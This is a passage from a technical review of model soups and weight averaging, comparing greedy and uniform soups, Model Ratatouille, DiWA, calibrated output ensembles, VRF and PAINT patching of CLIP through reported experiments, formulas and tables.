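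| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |

The greedy soup kept only five models. It was more accurate than the best single model, by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.92 points on the shifted sets. The uniform soup was even more accurate on the shifted sets but slightly less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet.

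ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to robustness, as it was for the learning rates in the WiSE-FT experiments. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the shifted sets. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 70 of these models in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, and the most robust one scored 78.1% on ImageNet and 50.7% on the shifted sets. The greedy soup matches that shifted accuracy, scores almost three points higher on ImageNet, and was built without shifted data.

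A uniform soup beat the best single model only when every model in it was accurate, as with 12 fine-tuned versions of ALIGN. An error barrier separates some models trained at high learning rates from the others, but these models also tend to have low accuracy, so the greedy procedure usually leaves them out.

Soups can also be combined with WiSE-FT. When Wortsman and colleagues interpolated between θ0 and individual fine-tuned models, models trained with the same image alterations often had similar curves of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy, even if their hyperparameters differed. This suggested that changing the hyperparameters might not be enough to get beyond the curve. Both kinds of soup lay beyond the curves of all the individual models, and interpolating between a soup and θ0 raised shifted accuracy further.

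### Larger image models and text classification

The largest test used ViT-G, an image classifier pretrained on Google's JFT-3B dataset. The greedy procedure chose 14 of the 58 fine-tuned models. The soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, then the highest published accuracy, and 85.02% on the shifted sets. The single model with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%.

These gains are small but statistically significant on ImageNet and on every shifted set except ObjectNet. The soup's two scores also beat the 90.78% and 84.68% obtained by picking the best single model separately for each test set, a comparison that favoured the single models. Each model in the soup was already an exponential moving average of the weights from one run, so averaging across runs can help even after averaging within them.

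The gain from averaging depends on pretraining. The greedy soup improved ImageNet accuracy less when the same small network was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger ImageNet collection that is less varied than CLIP's training data.

The results on text were weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied it in the other 10. For Google's T5-base, it gained 0.1 to 1.4 points. Uniform soups never beat the best model and sometimes failed completely, probably because the hyperparameter search included learning rates up to 10⁻³.

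Some of these gains reflect only a few more correct answers. T5-base's gain of 0.8 points on RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, comes from two more correct answers out of 277 validation examples. The scores are for the tasks' validation sets. If those sets were also used to build the soups, the greedy procedure could not have lowered a score, and the ten small wins would be weak evidence of improvement on new text.

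### Perpendicular or aligned task vectors

Two models fine-tuned from the pretrained weights θ0 have task vectors τ1 = θ1 − θ0 and τ2 = θ2 − θ0, which are the changes fine-tuning made to their weights. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helped more when their task vectors were closer to perpendicular. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of their 70 CLIP models and concluded that merging works when the task vectors are well aligned. Many merged models were worse than the better of their two originals on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and only some were better on both.

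The two studies measured different gains. The 2022 measure is

Acc(½θ1 + ½θ2) − ½[Acc(θ1) + Acc(θ2)]

which compares the merged model with the mean accuracy of the two originals. The 2026 study compared it with the better original. If the originals score 80% and 70% and the merged model scores 77%, it is 2 points above the mean but 3 points below the better model. In general,

gain over the better model = gain over the mean − ½|Acc(θ1) − Acc(θ2)|

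Pairs of models at wide angles could therefore gain a lot by the 2022 measure and still lose by the 2026 measure, if their accuracies also differ more. This is plausible because training two models with different learning rates can change both the angle between them and the gap in their accuracy.

They also merged the models differently. In 2022, the merged model was the plain midpoint. The 2026 study used Model Stock, a rule that sets the weights W of each layer to

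W = W0 + λ(τ1 + τ2)/2, with λ = 2c/(1 + c)

where W0 is the layer's pretrained weights, τ1 and τ2 are the parts of the task vectors for that layer, and c is the cosine between them. The plain midpoint corresponds to λ = 1. With c = 0.9, λ is 0.95, so the result is close to the midpoint. With c = 0.1, λ is only 0.18, so most of the fine-tuning is undone. At c = 0, the layer goes all the way back to its pretrained weights.

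The starting model for these runs had 75.4% accuracy on ImageNet, lower than nearly all the fine-tuned models. Model Stock moves the midpoint of a poorly aligned pair back towards the starting model, so the result would tend to have low ImageNet accuracy even if the midpoint itself were good.

Some pairs in the 2026 study did far worse than this. In one case, two models with about 76% accuracy on ImageNet merged into one with 13%. The 2022 analysis of angles used only learning rates below 10⁻⁴, because accuracy can fall when interpolating between the weights of models trained at higher rates.

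The direct evidence that alignment helps merging is also limited. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show the cosines for only two pairs, one randomly chosen from those that merged well and one from those that merged badly, which can't establish a relationship across 2,415 pairs. More alignment also can't always help, because if two task vectors have the same length and direction, the models are identical and averaging them changes nothing.

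The results therefore don't contradict each other. The 2022 result suggests that plain averaging gains more over the mean when the models have moved in different directions, provided there is no barrier between them. The 2026 result suggests that weak alignment is a warning sign when merging with Model Stock. Neither result shows whether the plain midpoint of two poorly aligned models will beat the better one. Plotting the midpoint's gain over the better model against the angle for the same 2,415 pairs could answer this.

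Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested alignment for choosing a soup's members. Their similarity-filtered greedy soup starts with the model that is best on ImageNet and adds another if its task vector's average cosine similarity to those already in the soup is above a threshold. These soups performed about as well as the ordinary greedy soup. They call the method data-free because it doesn't test each candidate soup, though finding the best starting model still requires labelled data. The filter may work by excluding outliers, in which case its success would not show that closer alignment is better among the remaining models.

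### Model Ratatouille

If differences between the models help, a developer could create more of them by starting the runs from different weights. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, did this by reusing models that had already been fine-tuned on other tasks. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a pretrained model.
2. Fine-tune a copy on each of several other tasks, called auxiliary tasks, or download copies that other people have fine-tuned.
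3. Replace each copy's last layer with the same new one, trained for the target task on the features of the original pretrained model.
4. Fine-tune every copy on the target task.
5. Average the results, either uniformly or greedily.

Sharing the last layer in step 3 helps keep the models close enough to average. Ramé and colleagues tested the method with the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and five image collections as in the SWAD experiments, again leaving out one domain at a time. For each collection, the other four served as auxiliary tasks. Of the 20 runs, four went through each auxiliary task and four started directly from the pretrained model. The table gives accuracy on the left-out domains. "Auxiliary task first" means picking the run with the best validation accuracy instead of averaging.

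| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best run | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
| Auxiliary task first, best run | 89.0 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 65.6 |
| Uniform soup | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Greedy soup | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
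| Ratatouille, greedy | 90.5 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 67.9 |

Averaging the runs in a uniform soup gains 2.0 points over the best ordinary run, and the auxiliary tasks add another 0.5, mainly on PACS and OfficeHome.

None of the auxiliary tasks is similar to TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs. Picking one run lowered accuracy on it by 3.7 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but averaging all the runs avoided the loss. A developer using the uniform average therefore doesn't need to know which auxiliary task will help.

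The greedy soup scored 2.6 points lower than the uniform one on TerraIncognita. It kept only a few models, chosen for their accuracy on the training domains, which poorly predicted accuracy on the held-out domain. The greedy soup's guarantee covers only data similar to the validation set.

Ramé and colleagues also examined whether diversity explains the gains. They call two models diverse if they make mistakes on different examples. On OfficeHome, with art as the missing domain, more diverse pairs gained more from averaging, measured against the mean of the two originals as in the 2022 study of angles. More direct evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they averaged groups of models where only some had first been fine-tuned on DomainNet. The averaged model was most accurate when about half the group had been.

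The starting weights can differ only as long as the fine-tuned models can still be averaged. Interpolation usually worked between models trained on different auxiliary tasks. It failed when the auxiliary task was a medical dataset far from ImageNet and the target was also unlike ImageNet, as with TerraIncognita or images of tumour tissue.

### Soups in retrieval and language models, 2025 and 2026

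Soups have become common in embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can find related texts. In *EmbeddingGemma*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) averaged runs of Google's model that used different mixtures of training data. On a multilingual benchmark of more than 100 tasks, three of these runs scored 60.4, 60.4 and 60.1, and the soup scored 61.2. The soup beat the best of the three in eight of the nine types of task and tied in the other. Schechter Vera and colleagues suggest that the mixtures made the models good at different things.

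*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes three models that search for documents by their visual appearance. Each is an average of runs with different data and random seeds, eight runs for the smallest model and four for each of the others. The averaged models beat their best individual runs by 0.8% at 3 billion weights, 1.0% at 4 billion and 1.5% at 8 billion. Three cases are too few to tell whether larger models benefit more, especially as the number of runs also differed.

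The gains are smaller when all the runs follow the same recipe. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) averaged four runs of a model that reorders search results, three of which used the same random seed. On two benchmarks, the averaged model scored 0.641 and 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.001 and 0.003 above the individual runs' mean scores, which is close to the random variation between runs.

*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested every soup that could be made from four runs that differed only in their seed. Pairs gained 0.4 points over the mean of their members (95% confidence interval −0.2 to +0.9), and the soup of all four gained 0.3 (−0.6 to +1.3). The test had 743 items, so it could have missed a small benefit. These four cases fit the idea that soups need varied members, but they involve different tasks and measures, and none of them compares varied data with varied seeds.

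Many developers give every run an equal share of the average. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which averages checkpoints both within and across language-model runs, examines when equal shares are best. If the runs have independent errors of the same typical size, equal shares minimise the variance of the average. For two runs, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 leave 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of the variance of a single run, whereas 0.8 and 0.2 leave 68%. But developers often select checkpoints by validation loss, which can make the errors related, and the best shares then depend on that relationship.

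Soups of models that generate text have also done well on some tests. *POINTS-Long* (2026) averaged two checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images and video. The checkpoints were trained at different learning rates, and averaging them raised scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points across benchmarks.

Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain. Their technical report, *Limite 1B*, describes a language model for mathematics with one billion weights. They continued training the pretrained model in three separate runs on about 6 billion tokens of high-quality data, with different data orders and learning-rate settings. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with and without a prompt that makes the model reason before answering.

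| Model | Without reasoning prompt (%) | With reasoning prompt (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the extra training | 61.8 | 59.2 |
| Run A | 67.4 | 73.0 |
| Run B | 66.2 | 74.6 |
| Run C | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| Uniform soup | 68.4 | 80.2 |

The soup beat the best run by 1.0 point without the reasoning prompt and by 5.6 points with it. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, the soup scored 17 points below the model before the extra training when neither used the reasoning prompt. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the worked examples in the prompt, written in the style of MATH-500, did not suit GSM8K well and that the soup was more sensitive to the mismatch. They give no GSM8K scores for the three separate runs, so the loss could come from the extra training rather than the averaging.

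## Averaging weights compared with averaging outputs, from 2022

An output ensemble averages the logits or probabilities of k models. Training takes the same amount of computation as for a soup of those models, but the ensemble needs k passes per input and k sets of weights in memory instead of one. An ensemble of the 72 CLIP models in the soup experiments would need 72 times as much computation per image as their soup. The two methods often give similar predictions, so the extra computation is worthwhile only in some cases.

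### Why the two averages nearly agree

Let θ̄ be the average of the weights θ_1, …, θ_k, and let d_i = θ_i − θ̄ be model i's difference from it. Expanding the logits around the average gives

f(x, θ_i) ≈ f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄)·d_i + ½ d_iᵀ∇²f(x, θ̄)d_i

where ∇²f contains the second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change as the weights change. If we average this over all k models, the middle term disappears because the differences d_i add up to zero:

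(1/k) Σ f(x, θ_i) ≈ f(x, θ̄) + (1/2k) Σ d_iᵀ∇²f(x, θ̄)d_i

The left side is the output ensemble, and the first term on the right is the soup. The gap between them grows with the square of the distance between the models. The same was true in the toy network y = abx, where the last term accounts for the entire gap.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that the losses of the soup and the ensemble also differ only by a term of this order.

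### Which one has the lower loss

The expansion limits the size of the gap but leaves open which average is better. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for two models θA and θB. It compares the cross-entropy loss of the soup (1 − α)θA + αθB with that of an ensemble that averages the logits in the same proportions:

L_soup − L_ens ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · [−L″_soup + β² · E_x Var_Y(Δf_Y(x))]

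A positive value means the ensemble has the lower loss. L″_soup is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α, which is positive where the loss curves upwards. Δf(x) is the difference between the two models' logits for each class. The variance weights each class by the soup's probability for it on input x, and E_x averages the variance over inputs. β multiplies all the logits so that the soup's probabilities better match how often it is right.

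The loss can curve along the line for two reasons. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the logits, which contributes the variance term, and the logits can follow a curved path as α changes. Only curved logits make the soup differ from the ensemble, so the formula subtracts the variance term from the total curvature. If the logits change linearly, the two terms cancel. The soup therefore does better than the ensemble only when the loss curves upward by more than the variance term.

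The curvature term is small where the loss is nearly linear along the line between the two models' weights. Near the top of a loss barrier, it favours the ensemble. The variance term never favours the soup, but it is small if the two models have similar logits or if the soup is confident. For example, with two classes whose logit gap differs by 2 between the models, the variance is 1 if the soup gives each class a probability of 0.5, but only 0.04 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

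Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 models with different learning rates, image alterations and random seeds, at 11 values of α. Six of the pairs combined a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. They excluded runs with the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, which end far from the starting weights, where the approximation should be poor. For the remaining runs, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured differences in both loss and error, and usually had the right sign for the loss. Fixing β at 1 instead of fitting it made the predictions of error much worse.

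Computing the curvature requires labelled data and the soup's loss at several values of α. A developer with those could measure the soup's and the ensemble's losses directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining a result than for choosing a method.

### Scores of soups and ensembles

The table compares soups and ensembles built from the 72 CLIP ViT-B/32 models. Wortsman and colleagues averaged logits in the ensembles. The greedy ensemble, like the greedy soup, adds models one at a time by validation accuracy.

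| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The uniform soup and the full ensemble contain the same models, so they make the cleanest comparison. The ensemble is 1.2 points better on ImageNet, and the soup is 0.7 points better on the shifted sets. The greedy versions differ in the same directions, though they may contain different models. With the much larger ViT-G, the greedy ensemble matched the greedy soup on ImageNet but scored 0.7 points lower on the shifted sets. Later work attributes the soup's advantage under shift to how an averaged network combines the models' features.

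The learning rate also matters. For pairs trained at low rates, the soup and the ensemble had similar but mediocre accuracy, and at moderate rates both did well. At high rates the ensemble was clearly better than the soup, but neither matched its own accuracy at moderate rates.

A developer could also distil an ensemble into a single network. Wortsman and colleagues tried this with three models fine-tuned with different image alterations. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the distilled network scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 47.5% on the shifted sets, compared with 80.1% and 49.8% for a soup of the three. Distillation took about as much compute as training the three models, because random changes to the images required all three to process every training batch again.

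### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Ramé and colleagues used the near-equality of soups and ensembles to extend a standard analysis of ensembles to averaged weights. Suppose M training runs follow the same random recipe, which might include drawing the hyperparameters at random. With squared error as the loss, the expected error of their averaged weights on shifted data is

E[bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov] + O(Δ²)

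- The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction of all the models the recipe could produce.
- The variance, var, measures how much the predictions of individual runs scatter around that average.
- The covariance, cov, measures how far two runs tend to err in the same direction on the same input.
- The locality term, O(Δ²), depends on the squared distance between the models' weights and their average.

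For example, if the squared bias is 2, the variance 4 and the covariance 1, a single model has an expected error of 6. Leaving out the locality term, the error falls to 4.5 with two models and 3.15 with twenty, but cannot go below 3. If all the runs made identical predictions, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would not reduce the error.

The expected error of an output ensemble has the same first three terms but no locality term. Varied training runs lower the covariance, but their weights tend to lie further apart, which increases the locality term. The analysis gives the order of the locality term but not its sign, so it can't explain why averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging outputs.

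The decomposition also suggests which shifts averaging can help with. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that variance grows when the inputs look less like the training data, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on paintings. Bias grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Averaging reduces variance but not bias, and it failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label is reversed at test time. This argument applies to training runs that use the same recipe. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version are trained with different recipes and can have different biases, so interpolating between them might still reduce bias.

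Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA (Diverse Weight Averaging), is in practice a model soup. The runs start from the same weights and use hyperparameters drawn from moderate ranges. They tested it on DomainBed, a benchmark that includes the five image collections from the SWAD experiments and leaves one domain out of training at a time. The table gives average accuracy on the left-out domains. All runs began fine-tuning with the same last layer, which was random in one setting and already trained, with the rest of the network fixed, in the other.

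| Method | Passes per image | Random last layer (%) | Trained last layer (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single run | 1 | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Output ensemble of 20 runs | 20 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, greedy choice from 20 runs | 1 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 1 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 1 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The averaged weights roughly matched the ensemble with a twentieth of the compute at inference. The 68.0% comes from 60 runs on three splits of the training data, so more varied data may explain part of that gain.

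These results depend on keeping the models close. On the art images in OfficeHome, one of the five collections, Ramé and colleagues relaxed each condition in turn, with 20 models:

| Runs | Averaged weights (%) | Averaged outputs (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same initial last layer, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 |
| Different initial last layers, moderate hyperparameters | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| Same initial last layer, extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 |

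Using different last layers improved the ensemble but made the averaged weights worse. With 60 models, the best ensemble scored 68.5% and the best weight average 67.7%. If computation were not a constraint, the ensemble would be the better choice here.

### Calibrated ensembles

Output ensembles can also combine networks of different designs, whose weights can't be averaged. In the WiSE-FT experiments, Wortsman and colleagues combined zero-shot CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, a separately trained image classifier. EfficientNet-L2 alone scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 71.5% on the five shifted sets. An ensemble with a quarter of the weight on CLIP raised these scores to 88.6% and 76.5%.

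When two models disagree, the more confident one has more influence on the average, which can make the prediction worse if its confidence is unjustified. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is right on 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.7. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives lemon a probability of 0.99 when 0.70 would be justified, while a more robust model gives orange 0.80. With only these two classes, the average is 0.595 for lemon and 0.405 for orange. Using 0.70 instead of 0.99 gives lemon 0.45 and orange 0.55, which changes the prediction from lemon to orange.

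Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, correct for this in three steps:

1. Take a standard model, which is better on the reference distribution, and a robust model, which is better on shifted data.
2. Divide each model's logits by a constant, called the temperature, chosen so that its average confidence on reference validation data equals its accuracy there.
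3. Average the two models' probabilities equally.

The robust models included zero-shot CLIP and networks with only the last layer fine-tuned. Averaged over eleven natural shifts, the standard models scored 88.7% on reference data and 65.2% on shifted data. The robust models scored 86.8% and 72.3%, and the calibrated ensembles scored 90.3% and 74.5%.

Kumar and colleagues also included three datasets designed so that a misleading feature reverses its meaning under the shift. For example, one shows water birds mostly over water in training, then swaps the backgrounds. On these three datasets, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its two members, as their analysis predicted. Over all fourteen datasets, the ensemble scored 74.7% on shifted data, barely above the robust models' 74.6%. It scored 73.1% without calibration, and choosing the two models' shares by accuracy on reference data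 gave 72.1%.

The ensemble improved accuracy even though the models, which were calibrated on reference data, were not calibrated on shifted data. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly confident predictions. Between reference and shifted data, it rose from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard models and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust models.

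Calibration may also be unnecessary for some pairs of models. Wortsman and colleagues used uncalibrated ensembles of zero-shot CLIP and other models to reduce the trade-off between accuracy on the reference distribution and accuracy under shift. When they fine-tuned only CLIP's last layer, the fine-tuned model had the larger gap between its top two logits on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model generally had the larger gap under shift. Averaging the logits therefore tended to favour the better model in each setting.

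It is not settled whether ensembles should average logits or probabilities. Kumar and colleagues found probabilities somewhat more reliable under distribution shift. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging logits was best at every size for ensembles of two to eight audio and video models, followed by calibrated probabilities and then raw ones. That comparison used CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions, and did not test distribution shift.

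### A different mix for each input

An output ensemble can also change its mix from one input to the next. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, do this with a method called VRF. They collect the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and store the fine-tuned encoder's vector for each. For a new image x, they measure the distance d(x) to these vectors, using a near neighbour instead of the very nearest to limit the effect of wrong labels. The share given to the fine-tuned model is

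ω(x) = 1/(1 + e^((d(x) − a)/b))

where they choose a and b by accuracy on reference validation data. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, an image at distance 0.4 gives the fine-tuned model a share of 0.86, and one at distance 1.6 gives it 0.46. The closest test images were mostly of finely distinguished species, such as particular newts and butterflies, while the most distant included tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

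The justification comes from minimising variance. If the two models' errors are independent with variances V_0 and V_1, a mix that gives the fine-tuned model a share ω has variance (1 − ω)²V_0 + ω²V_1. This is smallest at ω = V_0/(V_0 + V_1), so if the zero-shot model's variance is three times as large, the fine-tuned model should get 75%. The variances for a single image are unknown, so the distance stands in for them. Zhu and colleagues justify this with experiments in which the fine-tuned model's accuracy advantage shrank steadily as the distance grew.

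They also compare weight interpolation with output averaging for the same pretrained and fine-tuned models. They chose α for both by ImageNet validation accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on the five shifted sets.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned | 76.2 / 44.2 | 81.3 / 53.7 |
| Averaged weights | 77.9 / 50.5 | 82.5 / 60.6 |
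| Averaged outputs | 77.3 / 50.0 | 82.2 / 60.2 |
| VRF | 77.6 / 52.0 | 82.3 / 61.8 |

With a constant α, averaging weights was slightly better than averaging outputs on both measures and took half the compute at inference. ImageNet-R was the only shifted set where averaging outputs was better, by 1.6 to 2.0 points. VRF scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than averaged weights under shift, but 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on ImageNet.

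VRF has to run both models, but this adds little computation if fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because the two models then share an encoder. In that setting, VRF raised accuracy under distribution shift from 57.8% to 58.5%. Zhu and colleagues note that the method may fail when the pretrained model contains little information about the task.

Changing the mix for each input does not always help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes ensembles of language models in which each model's share varied from token to token, depending on how uncertain the model was or how much it differed from the rest. None of these rules improved on the simple baseline on data unlike the training data. Unlike VRF, these rules used no record of where each model had gone wrong.

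### Calibration of averaged models

Soups lack the calibration benefit of ensembles, which is one of the main reasons to use an ensemble. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that ensembling them improved calibration, while averaging their weights into a soup did not have the same effect. When an ensemble's members disagree on an input, averaging their outputs usually makes the ensemble less confident, which corrects for the overconfidence common in neural networks. A soup is a single network and can remain confident on the same input, so its logits can differ enough from the ensemble's to affect calibration even when the two have similar accuracy.

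Calibrating a soup with a temperature can provide part of this benefit with less computation, since the soup still needs only one forward pass. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes ensembles as the standard method for estimating uncertainty but notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual models are calibrated. Ensembles may keep an advantage under shift. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that they were better calibrated than single models on shifted data with every calibration method tested.

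Calibrating each member does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites earlier work in which ensembles of calibrated members became underconfident, because averaging can raise accuracy while lowering confidence. Fitting the temperature to the ensemble as a whole avoids this.

Two medical imaging studies from November 2026 tested how well simple averaging of model outputs works. For chest X-rays, *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.397 for raw averaging and 0.013 for calibrated averaging. Full stacking, which trains a further model on all the members' outputs, did not beat calibrated averaging in any of six analyses. For brain scans, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found that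 a simple average of six models was the best calibrated method, with an error of 0.019, but no ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single model. The six models made largely the same mistakes, including 52 test images that all of them got wrong, so averaging could correct few errors.

Weight averaging did much worse in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which tested neural networks on graphs, such as papers linked by citations. In classification, even the best soup was less accurate than the worst single model, and the soups' probabilities were worse still. Members of such ensembles usually start from different random weights. If these did, a loss barrier between them probably caused the poor results.

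## Adding new skills without losing old ones, from 2022

Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, using either reference or shifted data. Developers may also care about unrelated tasks that the pretrained model already does well. Fine-tuning can make the model worse at these tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, CLIP can get worse at recognising dogs after it is fine-tuned to read house numbers.

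Retaining an old skill is a different problem from generalising a new one. The pretrained model already has the old skill, so moving the weights far enough back towards θ0 will always recover it. The difficulty is keeping the new skill as well. Generalising a new skill means doing the new task in conditions that the fine-tuning data did not cover. The pretrained model may be unable to do that task in any conditions, so going back to θ0 does not solve the problem. Interpolation helps here only if the resulting model combines what it learned about the task in fine-tuning with what it learned about varied conditions in pretraining.

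### Patching CLIP

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, wanted to improve CLIP on tasks it does badly without making it worse at others. Their method, PAINT (Patching with Interpolation), has three steps:

1. Fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on the new task, leaving the text encoder and the caption vectors unchanged.
2. Interpolate between the image encoder's weights before and after fine-tuning, at many values of α.
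3. Keep the α with the highest average accuracy on held-out examples of the new task and of a task that CLIP already did well.

Unlike WiSE-FT, PAINT keeps the caption vectors fixed, so the patched model can still classify images into any set of classes described in words. Keeping the vectors fixed made almost no difference to accuracy on the three tasks where Ilharco and colleagues checked.

The experiments used nine tasks on which training a new last layer on CLIP's features had beaten zero-shot CLIP by more than ten points. These included recognising handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, car models and land use in satellite images. ImageNet was the task to preserve. PAINT raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points, depending on the task, and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Preserving CIFAR-10 or a set of food photographs instead of ImageNet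 led to similar choices of α.

As in the WiSE-FT experiments, interpolation could match early stopping, lower learning rates and penalties on distance from θ0. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to each weight according to how much it matters for earlier data, did slightly better than PAINT on digits and satellite images but worse on photographs of scenes. The method needs some of the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP, so Ilharco and colleagues tested it on an open reproduction of the model.

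Developers with the pretraining data could also continue training on it during fine-tuning. This did better than PAINT on a small CLIP model pretrained with batches of 512 examples. It did no better on a model pretrained with batches of about 32,000, because continuing pretraining in the small batches that fit on one machine lowered ImageNet accuracy even without any fine-tuning data.

PAINT works better on larger models. To measure this, Ilharco and colleagues compare the best single compromise with what two separate choices of α could achieve:

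gap = ½[max_α A_old(α) + max_α A_new(α)] − max_α ½[A_old(α) + A_new(α)]

A_old and A_new are the accuracies on the old and new tasks. If the best score on the line is 76% for the old task and 98% for the new one, and the best single compromise scores 75% and 96%, the gap is the difference between the two averages, 87 − 85.5 = 1.5 points. The gap shrank as CLIP models grew. Fine-tuning changed the larger models less, as measured by the angle between the original and fine-tuned weights and by the similarity of their features. This may explain the smaller gap, since interpolation tends to be safer over short distances.

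### Nine tasks in one model

Ilharco and colleagues also tried three ways of adding all nine tasks to one model. Joint patching fine-tunes on all the tasks together and interpolates once. Sequential patching takes one task at a time, and each patched model becomes the starting point for the next task. Parallel patching fine-tunes nine copies of CLIP separately and interpolates between θ0 and the average of their weights.

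Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy on the nine tasks. The sequential scores are averages over three task orders. The last row uses the original CLIP for ImageNet and a separate fine-tuned model for each task.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | 63.4 / 45.4 | 75.5 / 60.5 |
| Parallel | 60.1 / 64.8 | 75.1 / 79.3 |
| Sequential | 55.4 / 76.2 | 73.3 / 87.4 |
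| Joint | 61.5 / 86.8 | 75.2 / 92.5 |
| Ten separate models | 63.4 / 88.9 | 75.5 / 93.2 |

Joint patching of the larger model comes within a point of ten separate models on both measures, but it needs the data for every task at once. Sequential patching doesn't, but it loses more ImageNet accuracy because small losses add up over nine rounds. Even so, for ViT-B/32, sequential patching raised the average of the two scores by about 11 points over the original CLIP, while fine-tuning on the tasks in sequence without interpolation lowered it by 4.6.

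The arithmetic suggests one reason why parallel patching does worst. If δ_i is the change to the weights from fine-tuning in round i, the sequential model ends at

θ0 + α_1δ_1 + α_2δ_2 + … + α_9δ_9

Each round has its own α, which can be as high as 1. Later rounds may overwrite an earlier change, but they do not scale it down. The parallel model is

θ0 + (α/9)(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_9)

so it keeps at most a ninth of each task vector. Letting an optimiser choose a separate share for each task added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, but better mixes may exist. When Ilharco and colleagues tried parallel patching of ViT-L/14 with just digits and satellite images, equal shares gave an average accuracy of 86.9% over the two tasks and ImageNet, and an exhaustive search over separate shares found 90.9%.

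### Classes missing from the new task's data

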